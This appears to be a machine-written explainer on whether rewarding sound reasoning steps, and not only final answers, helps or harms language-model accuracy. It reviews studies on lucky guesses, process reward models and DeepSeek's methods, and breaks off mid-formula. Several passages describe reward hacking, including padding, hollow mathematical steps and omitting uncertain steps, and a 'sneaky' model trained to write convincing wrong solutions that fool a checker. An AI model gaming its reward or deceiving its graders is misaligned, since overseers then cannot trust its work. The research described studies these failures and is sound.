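# When rewarding sound intermediate reasoning improves final performance, and when it costs

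## What it means to reward reasoning as well as answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a math or science problem, a current model usually writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers improve this working through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and small changes to the model make well-rewarded attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, while a process reward depends on the quality of the steps that led to it.

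Safety researchers like process rewards because they push a model towards reasoning that people can inspect and endorse. The usual worry is that safer or better-behaved methods sometimes perform worse, a loss called the alignment tax. A method that made a model both better behaved and more capable would have a negative alignment tax, and companies would have a commercial reason to adopt it. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether process rewards are such a method. Psychologists face a similar puzzle over self-explanation, because learners who explain new material to themselves only sometimes benefit.

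### One problem, four attempts

For the OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people grade solutions to mathematics problems line by line. One problem was to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. A good chain of thought for this problem takes six steps.

1. Call the numerator x.
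2. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. Cross-multiplying, 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. That is, 5x = 6x − 14.
6. So x = 14.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) applies the language of reinforcement learning to reasoning. In these terms, the model is a policy, which is a rule that gives every possible next step a probability, given the problem and the text so far. Running the policy four times on this problem may produce four different chains. Suppose attempt A is the chain above. In attempt B, the model mistakenly writes 5x = 6x − 7 at step 5 but still answers 14. In attempt C, the reasoning is correct through step 5, but the model concludes that x = −14. In attempt D, the model misreads the denominator in the question as 7x − 3 and gets 2/3.

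An outcome reward gives A and B a 1, and C and D a 0. Group-relative policy optimisation, a common training method, then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*). Here both are 0.5, so A and B score +1 while C and D score −1. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so the update makes B's false line more likely and C's five good lines less likely. Some of this averages out over many problems, but a single number at the end gives little information about which parts of a long text were good. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

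If the reward is 1 only when the answer is right and the reasoning is sound, the four rewards become 1, 0, 0, 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Attempt A scores +1.73 and the other three −0.58, so training now discourages B's false line but still treats C and D alike. To tell C and D apart, the reward has to score individual steps. The general form in Bista's textbook is a sum of step scores, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. With one sixth of a point per sound step, C would earn 5/6.

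Step scores can come from a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. An outcome reward model instead scores the whole solution by how likely its final answer is to be correct. Lightman and colleagues trained their process reward model on about 800,000 human judgements of single steps.

### Four properties of a step

"Good step" can mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement in this literature comes from confusing them. A step is sound if it is valid given the problem and the steps before it. It makes progress if it raises the probability of reaching a right answer. It is legible if a human or machine checker can follow and judge it. A step can also be good in the sense that the answer depends on it.

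A reasoning step can be sound without being useful. Suppose that halfway through the fraction problem, the model remarks that 2,147,483,647 is a prime number. This is true, but it doesn't help solve the problem, and deleting it would change nothing. It would also be hard to confirm without a computer. Milder cases occur in practice. Lightman and colleagues told their graders to mark a step "neutral" if it was correct and reasonable, and "positive" only if it also moved towards the solution. Some early solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. When the researchers later combined step scores into a score for the whole solution, counting neutral steps as good worked best, so their scoring comes close to judging soundness alone.

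*Rewarding Progress* (2024) defines progress as the change in the likelihood of a correct final answer from before a step to after it. If a model finishes correctly 30% of the time from some point, and 60% of the time once it has written the next line, that line made progress of 0.3. A line can make progress without being true, following from the problem, or supporting the answer. For example, a model might write, "fractions with odd denominators are treacherous, so go slowly", and then work carefully. The rule is false, nothing in the problem supports it, and the answer doesn't depend on its being true. The line must still have changed something in the later text, because otherwise it couldn't have changed the odds of a correct answer.

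Attempt B's step "5x = 6x − 7" is legible, but it is false, it points towards x = 7, and the model didn't use it to reach its answer. A checker can also misjudge a clearly written solution. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), researchers trained a model in a "sneaky" role to write convincing wrong solutions. In the early rounds, a much smaller checking model eventually scored those solutions as high as the correct ones, or higher.

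Training a model to write legible solutions can also lower its accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model to be both correct and checkable, and it scored 22.3% on a test of school arithmetic. A model trained only to be correct scored 57.0%. When they kept that model unchanged and trained another to translate its solutions into checkable form, accuracy was 56.9%. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to read.

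A model's answer can depend on a reasoning step that is wrong. Suppose the chain contains the stray text "q13", which is wrong, unhelpful and unreadable, and the model then answers 13. If someone changes the text to "q12", the answer becomes 12. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) recommend this test of altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. They call a chain faithful when it reflects what the model relied on, and they treat validity as a separate property.

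A grader built for one of these properties is an imperfect grader of another. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) compared published results for process reward models built on the same base model. Some had learned from labels of whether each step was valid, others from estimates of how often a step led to a right answer. The second kind was markedly worse at spotting invalid steps. Two experiments that both report on "process rewards" may therefore have rewarded different things.

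### Sound or unsound, right or wrong

Reasoning can be sound or unsound, and the answer it reaches can be right or wrong. The awkward combination is the lucky guess, a right answer reached by unsound reasoning. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for graders of mathematics and engineering solutions, gives an example in which a model is asked for the area of a circle of radius 2. The model uses the formula for the circumference, 2πr, and gets 4π, which is also what the correct formula, πr², gives. A grader that checks only the answer gives full marks. But the two formulas agree at no other positive radius (at radius 3 they give 6π and 9π), so a model that learned this method from its reward would fail on circles of any other radius.

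In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to 79 very hard physics questions, and labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. The table shows their count for each combination and the reward it would earn.

| Reasoning | Final answer | Example | Count in Yeadon and colleagues | Outcome reward | Reward only if right and sound | Sum of step scores |
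|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | Attempt A | 130 | 1 | 1 | Full |
| Unsound | Right | The circle of radius 2 | 24 | 1 | 0 | Partial or none |
| Sound | Marked wrong | Correct working, faulty answer key | 0 | 0 | 0 | Full |
| Unsound | Wrong | Attempt D | 83 | 0 | 0 | Partial or none |

So about one in six solutions with a right answer contained an error. At most that share were lucky guesses in any strong sense, because the labels count every false step, including one whose effect later cancels out. The labels are also less certain than they look in the table. The physicists and a separate panel of models agreed only 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, and the lead author then settled the disputes.

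Other estimates vary widely, partly because the problems differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers. In *PRIME*, annotators found lucky guesses in 16.98% of responses to college-level problems. The survey by Lee and Hockenmaier cites a figure of 51.8% for flawed reasoning behind right answers on olympiad problems. Wang, Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba, found that right answers with flawed reasoning were extremely rare on a standard mathematics test, where a bad argument seldom produces the right number. When models only had to pick the better of two responses, a correct choice often came with a flawed critique, at a rate of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a small specialised model.

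A right answer is decent evidence of sound reasoning. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a panel of models look for defects in one model's solutions to competition problems. Solutions with wrong answers averaged 2.31 fatal defects, compared with 0.17 for those with right answers. So an outcome reward already favours sound reasoning to some degree, and the dispute is over how much a process reward adds.

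The row is empty partly because a complete and valid derivation from a well-posed question can't end in a false answer. Sound reasoning is therefore marked wrong only when something else fails. Often the answer key is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 questions closely and found 16 with a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. They corrected keys before grading, which helps keep their row empty. Sometimes the model never finishes. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam benchmark, examines 25 mathematics and statistics questions that a model's reasoning version got wrong and its plainer version got right. In 18 of them, the reasoning version had a plausible path but stopped short of a full answer. Sometimes the grader rejects a correct answer because of its notation. In the circle example, a rule-based grader rejects "4pi" because the key has "4π". An outcome reward penalises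 the reasoning in all these cases, whatever its quality.

### The sign of the tax

The question of cost needs a single measure. Throughout, the tax is

tax = final accuracy under outcome reward − final accuracy under outcome reward plus process reward,

with both models trained on the same budget. A positive tax means that rewarding the reasoning cost accuracy, and a negative tax means that it raised accuracy. Both signs can come out of one experiment. When Wang, Guo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model each way, average accuracy over seven tests was 43.15% with the outcome reward and 47.07% with soundness required as well, a tax of −3.92 percentage points. On one of the seven, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge called SuperGPQA, the figures were 41.26% and 31.60%, a tax of +9.66. An average can hide a large loss.

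The condition about budget matters because grading steps usually takes more resources than grading answers. A process reward model may need several passes over a solution, or a search through possible continuations, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). Suppose outcome reward reaches 60% after 1,000 hours of computing, and adding a process reward brings 63% but takes 1,500 hours. If outcome reward alone would have reached 64% with the extra 500 hours, the tax is +1, not the −3 given by comparing the 1,000-hour and 1,500-hour results. Human labelling raises the same difficulty, since money spent on judging steps could have bought more problems with known answers.

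### Selecting solutions and training on the grades

A step grader is used mainly to select among a model's solutions or to train the model. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N solutions, the grader ranks them, and the user keeps the top one, leaving the model unchanged. Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Six steps at 0.95 each give 0.74, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the product falls to 0.15, so a single doubtful step can greatly lower a solution's ranking. In training, the grades serve as rewards for updating the model.

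The same grader can work well for selection and badly for training. During selection, the solutions come from a model that never adapted to the grader, so a blind spot does harm only if a faulty solution happens to exploit it and outranks the rest. Training rewards the model being trained for moving towards the grader's blind spots, which can lead to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the intended quality stagnates or falls. Bista lists forms such as padding, because longer answers score better, and steps that look like serious mathematics but compute nothing. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also lists instability and needlessly long reasoning chains as risks of step-by-step feedback.

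Selection can find a right solution only if at least one of the N solutions is right, however good the grader is. Training can make the model commonly write solutions it once wrote rarely or never, so it can improve or worsen performance more than selection can.

The best-known claim in the field is the 2023 report by Lightman and colleagues that process supervision has a negative alignment tax. They compared how well two graders selected from the same pool of solutions, and deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote them. Their result therefore applies to selecting solutions, and they left open whether a model trained on the same grades would improve as much.

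## The case that rewarding sound steps pays for itself

Two arguments support rewarding sound steps on grounds of accuracy alone. Grading the steps shows where a failed solution went wrong, and it stops training from reinforcing lucky guesses. If these gains exceed the cost of the grading, a developer who cares only about right answers should still reward the reasoning.

The argument about locating errors is strongest on hard problems. Lightman and colleagues point out that most solutions to such problems contain an error somewhere, so a model learns very little from one more verdict of "wrong". A rough calculation shows how much difficulty matters. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a fair coin toss carries one bit. Suppose a model writes ten-step solutions and gets 5% of them right. Learning whether an answer is right then provides 0.29 bits on average.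 If the first error is equally likely to fall at any of the ten steps, learning its location provides 3.3 bits for each failed attempt, or 3.2 bits averaged over all attempts. For a model that gets 95% right, the verdict still provides 0.29 bits, but the location of the error averages only 0.17 bits because there is seldom an error to locate. Not all of this information helps the model improve, but step grades should help most on problems it usually fails.

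An outcome reward reinforces lucky guesses along with proper solutions, as in the example of the circle of radius 2. A reward that also requires sound reasoning does not reinforce those guesses.

### Early comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison on a language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems. In their most outcome-based method, they gave the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, trained it to imitate the ones with right answers, and repeated the cycle. In their most process-based method, they trained it to imitate solutions written by people. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer.

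The two methods had similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% for the outcome-based method and 22.3% for the process-based one. They differed much more in their reasoning. Among solutions with correct answers, 19.8% contained a wrong step after outcome-based training, compared with 11.4% after process-based training. One problem asked how many face masks Tyrion uses every 2 days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly calculated 6 and then 12, but on the way it wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day". That sentence wouldn't help a pupil, but the arithmetic is correct, which may be one reason why so many faulty steps had so little effect on the answers.

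Uesato and colleagues came closer to testing rewards for good steps when they took a model that had learned to imitate people's solutions and trained it further in three ways. One version imitated its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another imitated the solutions that an outcome reward model ranked highest. The third built each solution one step at a time, always taking the step that a process reward model ranked highest, and then imitated the result. With majority voting, their error rates were 20.2%, 17.8% and 17.6%, respectively. With a single solution per problem, the rates were 35.0%, 31.2% and 34.4%.

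Step rewards beat plain answer-checking, but an outcome reward model did about as well as step rewards with voting and clearly better without voting. The outcome reward model behaved much like a step grader. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the right-or-wrong labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that spotting a bad step is easier to learn than working out the answer. If so, rewarding soundness does help, but developers may not need step labels to do it. The researchers warn that this may hold only in mathematics, where false steps seldom lead to right answers. The comparison was also uneven, because the process reward model had human labels for only 1,560 solutions, while the outcome reward model learned from 96 solutions to each of about 7,000 problems.

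Sounder reasoning also made it easier to tell which answers to trust. When the researchers used a reward model to filter out the 30% of questions with the least certain answers, the error rate on the rest fell to about a fifth of its original level for the model trained to imitate people's solutions, and to about a third for the outcome-trained model.

These figures are imprecise. The share of flawed solutions after outcome-based training could be as low as 7.9%, if both human raters had to object to a step, or as high as 31.7%, if only one did. After process-based training, the range was 4.8% to 18.0%. The researchers did not report repeated training runs or equalise the amount of computing, and they used test-set errors to choose the best of five rounds of training.

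The following year, Lightman and colleagues reported a clear gain in final accuracy on harder problems. A model based on GPT-4 generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The process reward model chose a solution with the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems, beating both an outcome reward model and a majority vote. Its lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it could score too highly.

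That comparison wasn't like for like. The outcome reward model had about ten times as much training data, while the process reward model had mostly studied wrong solutions that the researchers had picked for being convincing. They therefore ran a controlled version with smaller models, in which the large process reward model took the place of the human graders. It labelled one set of solutions, and new graders learned from three versions of the labels:

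- **Step labels** gave every step up to the first error.
- **Soundness labels** said only whether the whole solution was free of errors.
- **Answer labels** said only whether the final answer matched the key.

Graders trained on step labels were the best at choosing solutions, whether they had learned from 1 solution per problem or 200. Graders trained on soundness labels came second, and those trained on answer labels came last. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds, which few later studies have done.

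This design separates the two arguments. Soundness labels and answer labels both give one verdict per solution and differ mainly on lucky guesses, so the performance gap between them suggests that rewarding lucky guesses does harm. Step labels also show where the error is, and they improved performance further. One possible confound is that a small model may find the judgements of a larger, related model easier to learn than an answer key, whatever those judgements are about.

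The controlled version may also explain the near-tie at DeepMind. A small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of answer labels, and step labels did better only as their number grew. The researchers found that choosing convincing wrong solutions to label reduced the number of labels needed for the same performance by a factor of about 2.6.

To test whether the advantage carried over to new material, they used questions from American school examinations and mathematics competitions that were too recent to be in the model's training data. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

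| Test | Questions | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 competitions | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The outcome reward model did worse than a majority vote on all three school examinations, so what it had learned from answer labels transferred poorly. The process reward model beat the vote on every test. Its lead over the outcome reward model was smallest on the competition questions, at three or four out of 84. The tests are small enough that a single calculus question is worth more than two percentage points.

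The paper's claim of a negative alignment tax rests on these results. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, which announced them, left open whether they would hold outside mathematics. The results also came only from selecting among solutions, so they don't show whether training a model on the grades improves its reasoning.

### Withholding the reward from lucky guesses

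Lucky guesses can hold a model back only if they are common during training and training leaves them in place. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that both conditions held. Using another model as judge, they estimated that 20–40% of the right answers from three models rested on flawed reasoning. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an outcome reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers that rested on flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

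Some flaws behind right answers should harm a model's accuracy more than others. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted 131 such flaws from a small outcome-trained model. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In 22 cases, a wrong method gave the right number by coincidence, as when someone cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In 15, the error didn't affect the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x. Cancelling digits fails on almost every other fraction, so a model that learns to do it will lose accuracy. But failing to rule out zero usually doesn't change the answer, so penalizing it may do little for accuracy.

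Another 21 flaws were what the researchers call miracle steps, where a correct result appears after working that doesn't lead to it. To find out where these results came from, they made the model answer without any working. For the problems with miracle steps, the right answer was among its 64 most likely responses 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of lucky guess. They think the model had probably memorised some of the answers from its earlier training text. Memorised answers are the worst case for an outcome reward, because they earn full marks on practice problems but don't help the model solve new ones.

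Larger models also reach right answers through bad reasoning, though to a lesser degree. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that the small model had got right only through bad reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. GPT-5 got 29 right, 4 of them through flawed reasoning. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini got 25 right, 12 of them through flawed reasoning.

They then trained the small model with a grader that scored whole solutions against a list of criteria for each problem. It did better than outcome-only training on four mathematics tests and produced 71% fewer miracle steps. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts was both right and sound rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This measure excludes lucky guesses, which favours a model trained to avoid them, so plain accuracy may have risen less.

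Wang and colleagues, who built the *PRIME* benchmark, tested the most direct remedy and measured plain accuracy. Their reward is

R = I(O) × I(C),

where I(O) is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, and I(C) is 1 if a grader judges that the derivation is sound and leads to that answer. A wrong answer earns nothing wherever its first error falls, so this reward puts the argument from lucky guesses to the test without giving the model any help in locating errors. In the comparison condition, the reward was I(O) alone. Both conditions used the same grader, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, and ran for 300 training steps.

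Requiring sound reasoning raised average accuracy over seven tests from 37.12% to 41.70% for an 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.92 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. The largest gains came on competition mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, the larger model's accuracy rose from 28.85% to 37.14%. Accuracy rose in 13 of the 14 combinations of test and model.

The exception was SuperGPQA, where the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 41.26% to 31.60%. Rewarding soundness probably doesn't lower scores on this test in general, because the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 26.91% to 31.00%. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 40.44% when a smaller model from the grader's family judged its derivations, and 28.19% when a simple program checked only its answers. SuperGPQA scores seem to swing by ten points or more for reasons that have little to do with whether the reward covers the reasoning.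 These swings also make the four-point average gains less certain, because the paper reports no repeated runs. The conditions had equal numbers of training steps, but they may have used different amounts of computing, since a grader can take longer to check a derivation than an answer.

The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, detected only 45.92% of the lucky guesses in the benchmark. That figure probably understates the share it detected in training. To make the benchmark difficult, the researchers kept only solutions on which this same model gave conflicting verdicts over eight attempts, which excluded the lucky guesses it detected every time. Even so, the model being trained must still have been rewarded for some bad reasoning, and a better grader might have produced a larger gain.

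Refusing all credit for lucky guesses can slow learning early in training, when a model may have hardly any sound solutions to learn from. Ding and colleagues found that lucky guesses were most common on problems the model seldom got right. When they treated lucky guesses as wrong answers from the start, the model learned more slowly at first but later overtook one trained with an ordinary outcome reward. They concluded that lucky guesses help a model progress early in training but hinder it later.

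They solved this by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a lucky guess and −1 for a wrong answer. In group-relative training, the average reward for a group of attempts is then a − b, where a is the share of sound solutions and b is the share of wrong answers. A lucky guess scores above average when b is larger than a, and below average when b is smaller. If eight early attempts include one sound solution, three lucky guesses and four wrong answers, the average reward is −0.375, and each lucky guess scores +0.54 after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If eight later attempts include four sound solutions, three lucky guesses and one wrong answer, the average is +0.375 and each lucky guess scores −0.54. The reward automatically starts to discourage lucky guesses on each problem once the model solves it soundly more often than it gets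 it wrong.

With this reward, a 32-billion-parameter model's average over six tests of mathematics, programming and science rose from 51.0% to 54.8%, and accuracy improved on all six. The researchers also read 20 of each model's right answers on each of three tests. The number with flawed solutions fell from 4 to 2 on the 2024 AIME, from 1 to 0 on the 2025 AIME, and from 10 to 7 on a multiple-choice science test, where guessing is easier. In a smaller model, all three penalty strengths they tried beat the outcome reward's 32.1%, and the harshest did best, at 39.6%.

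Grading the reasoning added less than 20% to the training time. Using that time for more training with the outcome reward would probably not have closed the gap, because the outcome-trained model's accuracy dropped late in training. Ding and colleagues show their method ahead at nearly every point in training, though they don't report how much results varied between repeated runs.

### Giving credit for each correct step

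A reward that requires both a right answer and sound reasoning still gives all failures the same score. A training reward has to give partial credit to use the location of an error, and the evidence for partial credit is less clear. When Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the proportion of steps before its first error, it improved quickly and then stalled, having learned to leave out steps it was unsure about.

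Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided grading mistakes by inventing word problems that a program can check exactly. Each problem is a network of quantities, such as the numbers of lions and elephants in several zoos, in which some quantities depend on others. The program checks whether the model calculated each quantity from the right inputs and got the right value. The step score, R_pv, is the proportion of quantities that pass.

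They combined this score with the outcome reward, R_out, in two ways. The mixed reward is

R = αR_out + (1 − α)R_pv,

where α is the weight on the answer. The strict reward pays R_out only if R_pv is 1, and otherwise pays nothing. Take a problem with 12 quantities and a mixed reward with α = 0.2. A solution that gets nine quantities right and the answer wrong earns 0.8 × 9/12 = 0.6. One that gets nine right and still lands on the correct answer earns 0.8. Both earn nothing under the strict reward, and a perfect solution earns 1 under either.

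The researchers first taught a 100-million-parameter model to solve problems of 2 to 10 operations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations and tested it on problems of 15 to 20. Adding the step score to the reward raised single-attempt success on these longer problems by 4–5%. Among the mixtures, a weight of 0.2 on the answer gave the best balance, and the strict reward improved results further. Since the strict reward gives no partial credit, its success suggests that excluding unsound solutions mattered at least as much as locating errors.

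However, this study counts a solution as successful only if every quantity and the final answer are right. The strict reward trains a model for exactly that standard, so it could raise the score without increasing the number of right final answers. The result is evidence that models can learn sound reasoning that extends to longer problems, but it doesn't measure whether rewarding sound steps reduces final-answer accuracy. The checking program is also stricter than a human reader would be. It allows extra steps but counts a missing quantity as an error, so a valid shortcut fails. The experiment is otherwise tightly controlled. The conditions shared a starting model and a range of training problems, and the program takes very little compute to run. The paper does not report repeated runs for the different rewards.

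In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul measured final answers directly and reported a bigger gain. They trained versions of a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, rewarding each version with one point per right answer, the proportion of its steps that were correct, or a weighted mixture of the two. They also had 45 solutions from each version, except two trained with mixtures, checked for contradictions and unsupported jumps.

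| Training reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning | Difference from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.13% | 56% | 3.00 |
| Answer only | 53.75% | 40% | 3.64 |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.30% | – | – |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.40% | – | – |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10% | 60% | 3.49 |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% | 6.49 |

Rewarding only the steps gave the most right answers, ten points more than rewarding only the answer, but it also gave the worst reasoning. Only about 10 of the 45 solutions were valid, compared with 18 after training on answers alone, although the paper's abstract describes the step-trained model's reasoning as the more valid of the two. Its solutions often contradicted themselves, and they were long despite a penalty for exceeding one and a half times the reference length. The step reward compares only numbers, not the argument connecting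 them, so a model can be rewarded for correct calculations in a muddled solution. Supporters of process rewards do not intend to gain accuracy by making the reasoning worse. Basing a tenth of the reward on the answer lowered accuracy by less than three points and produced the most valid reasoning of all.

The mixture with 10% on the steps is another warning, because it did worse than rewarding the answer alone. The researchers suspect that the two parts of the reward pulled in different directions, and the arithmetic of group-relative training may explain how. If all five attempts at a problem have the right answer, they differ only in their step scores. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies those differences, even if they are small, so the model trains as if only the steps mattered. If some answers are right and others wrong, the answer part of the reward dominates. The influence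 of the steps may therefore vary greatly from problem to problem, even though their weight is fixed at 10%.

The main doubt about the ten-point gain comes from how the steps were graded. A step counted as correct if its result matched a calculation in GSM8K's reference solution to the problem. The last of those calculations normally gives the answer, so even the "steps only" reward rewarded correct answers. The earlier ones show how to reach it. The step-trained model thus learned from complete worked solutions, while the answer-trained model had only the final number for each problem. A sound solution that took a different route could also lose points.

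All the conditions used the same settings and number of training steps on one graphics processor, although longer solutions take more computing to generate. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers call the differences indicative, not statistically confirmed. Even with repeated runs, the design couldn't separate the benefit of grading steps from the benefit of having the worked solutions. Separating them would require training the answer-trained model on the same solutions before its reinforcement learning began, as DeepMind did with one of its models in 2022.

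## The case that rewarding the answer is enough

An answer key takes much less work to produce than a set of worked solutions. Many mathematics problems come with a known final answer, which a short program can compare with the model's, and code can be run on test cases. Neither check depends on how persuasive the working looks or needs retraining as the model changes. Some lucky guesses are rewarded, but a method that works only by coincidence fails on most other problems, so training on enough problems should favour methods that work generally. On this view, grading the steps adds work and a new source of error to a method that already works.

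### DeepSeek's verdict on process reward models

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes R1-Zero, a model rewarded only for right answers and for putting its working and answer inside the required tags. The researchers gave it no worked examples beforehand because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep it from finding better ones. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody rewarded either habit directly. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called the model "quite influential".

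The DeepSeek team had also tried process reward models, and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. In general reasoning, a single step is hard to define. Whether a step is correct is also hard to tell, since automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. The team also found that a trained grader leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the grader to keep up takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

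R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million solutions, 512 at each training step. If each solution had ten reasoning steps, grading them all would take 53 million judgements, roughly 67 times as many as Lightman and colleagues collected. People can't grade that many, so a developer who wants step grades at this scale has to train a model to give them.

The team found process reward models good at picking the best of several solutions and at guiding a search, but their benefits in large-scale training didn't justify the computation they required. The team cautioned that its failures didn't prove the approach incapable of producing good reasoning models. It reported no accuracy figures for the attempt, so nobody can calculate how much process rewards reduced performance, if at all. Guo and colleagues also avoided trained outcome reward models for reasoning tasks, because they feared reward hacking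 there too. Their experience therefore supports fixed rules over trained graders as much as it supports rewarding answers over steps.

DeepSeek did reward one property of the reasoning when training the final R1 model. R1-Zero had often mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. Performance fell slightly, but they kept the reward because people found the result easier to read. This is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding soundness, since a proof that switches languages halfway can still be valid.

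Ten months after R1's release, DeepSeek did train a model on grades of its reasoning, for writing proofs, which often have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observed that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and judged flawed proofs to be valid. They had mathematicians score proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed), and trained a grader to predict the scores. The grader could earn full marks for a correct score even if it invented the flaws it listed, so they trained a second grader to check that the flaws were real. The second grader's average rating of the criticisms' quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

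The proof-writing model then got 76% of its reward from the grader's score and 24% from assessing its own proof accurately. With a lot of computation at test time, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues abandoned the R1 team's rule against trained graders in reasoning tasks, but their grader scores each proof as a whole, so they never had to define a step.

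DeepSeek still relies on checking answers where that is easy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) treats simple rules and test cases as adequate for such tasks. The company has changed its approach to tasks that are hard to verify, where the model being trained also acts as the grader and scores responses against written criteria.

### Working out step scores from totals

R1-Zero shows that outcome rewards can improve a model a lot, but a process reward might have improved it more or achieved the same result with less data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain assumptions, learning from outcomes doesn't inherently need far more data than learning from process rewards.

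Their setting is a fixed collection of old solutions, each H steps long. At each step, the model is in some state and takes an action, such as writing the next line. The action earns a score. Process supervision gives the learner every score, while outcome supervision gives it only their sum, which lies between 0 and 1. The learner must use the collection to find a better policy without trying new solutions.

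From a set of candidate scoring rules, their method picks the one whose step scores, added up over each old solution, come closest to the recorded totals (it minimises the sum of squared differences). It then uses that rule to score each step in a second batch of solutions and passes the results to any algorithm designed for process rewards.

A small example shows how totals can be enough. Suppose each solution has two steps, A or B and then C or D, and its total is the sum of the two steps' values. The recorded totals are 0.7 for AC, 0.4 for AD and 0.5 for BC. Switching from C to D lowers the total by 0.3, so BD must total 0.2, even if nobody has tried it. The totals don't determine how much of AC's 0.7 comes from A and how much from C, but ranking the four solutions doesn't require that split.

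The fitted scores are reliable only for the kinds of solution in the collection, and a better policy will produce different ones. The analysis therefore has to include a measure of how well the old solutions cover the new ones. Trajectory concentrability is the largest ratio, over all possible whole solutions, of a solution's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. State-action concentrability is the largest such ratio over single combinations of state and action, using the probability that each policy reaches the combination by any route.

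These measures can differ greatly. Suppose a solution has 20 steps with two options each, the old policy chooses at random, and the new policy always takes the first option. The old policy produces the new policy's only solution with probability 1/2²⁰, so the ratio for whole solutions is about a million. If the state records only which step the model has reached, the ratio for single steps is 2, because the old policy takes the first option half the time at each step.

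Researchers had generally expected outcome supervision to depend on the larger ratio. Jia and colleagues proved that the smaller one is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in predicting a new policy's average total reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n),

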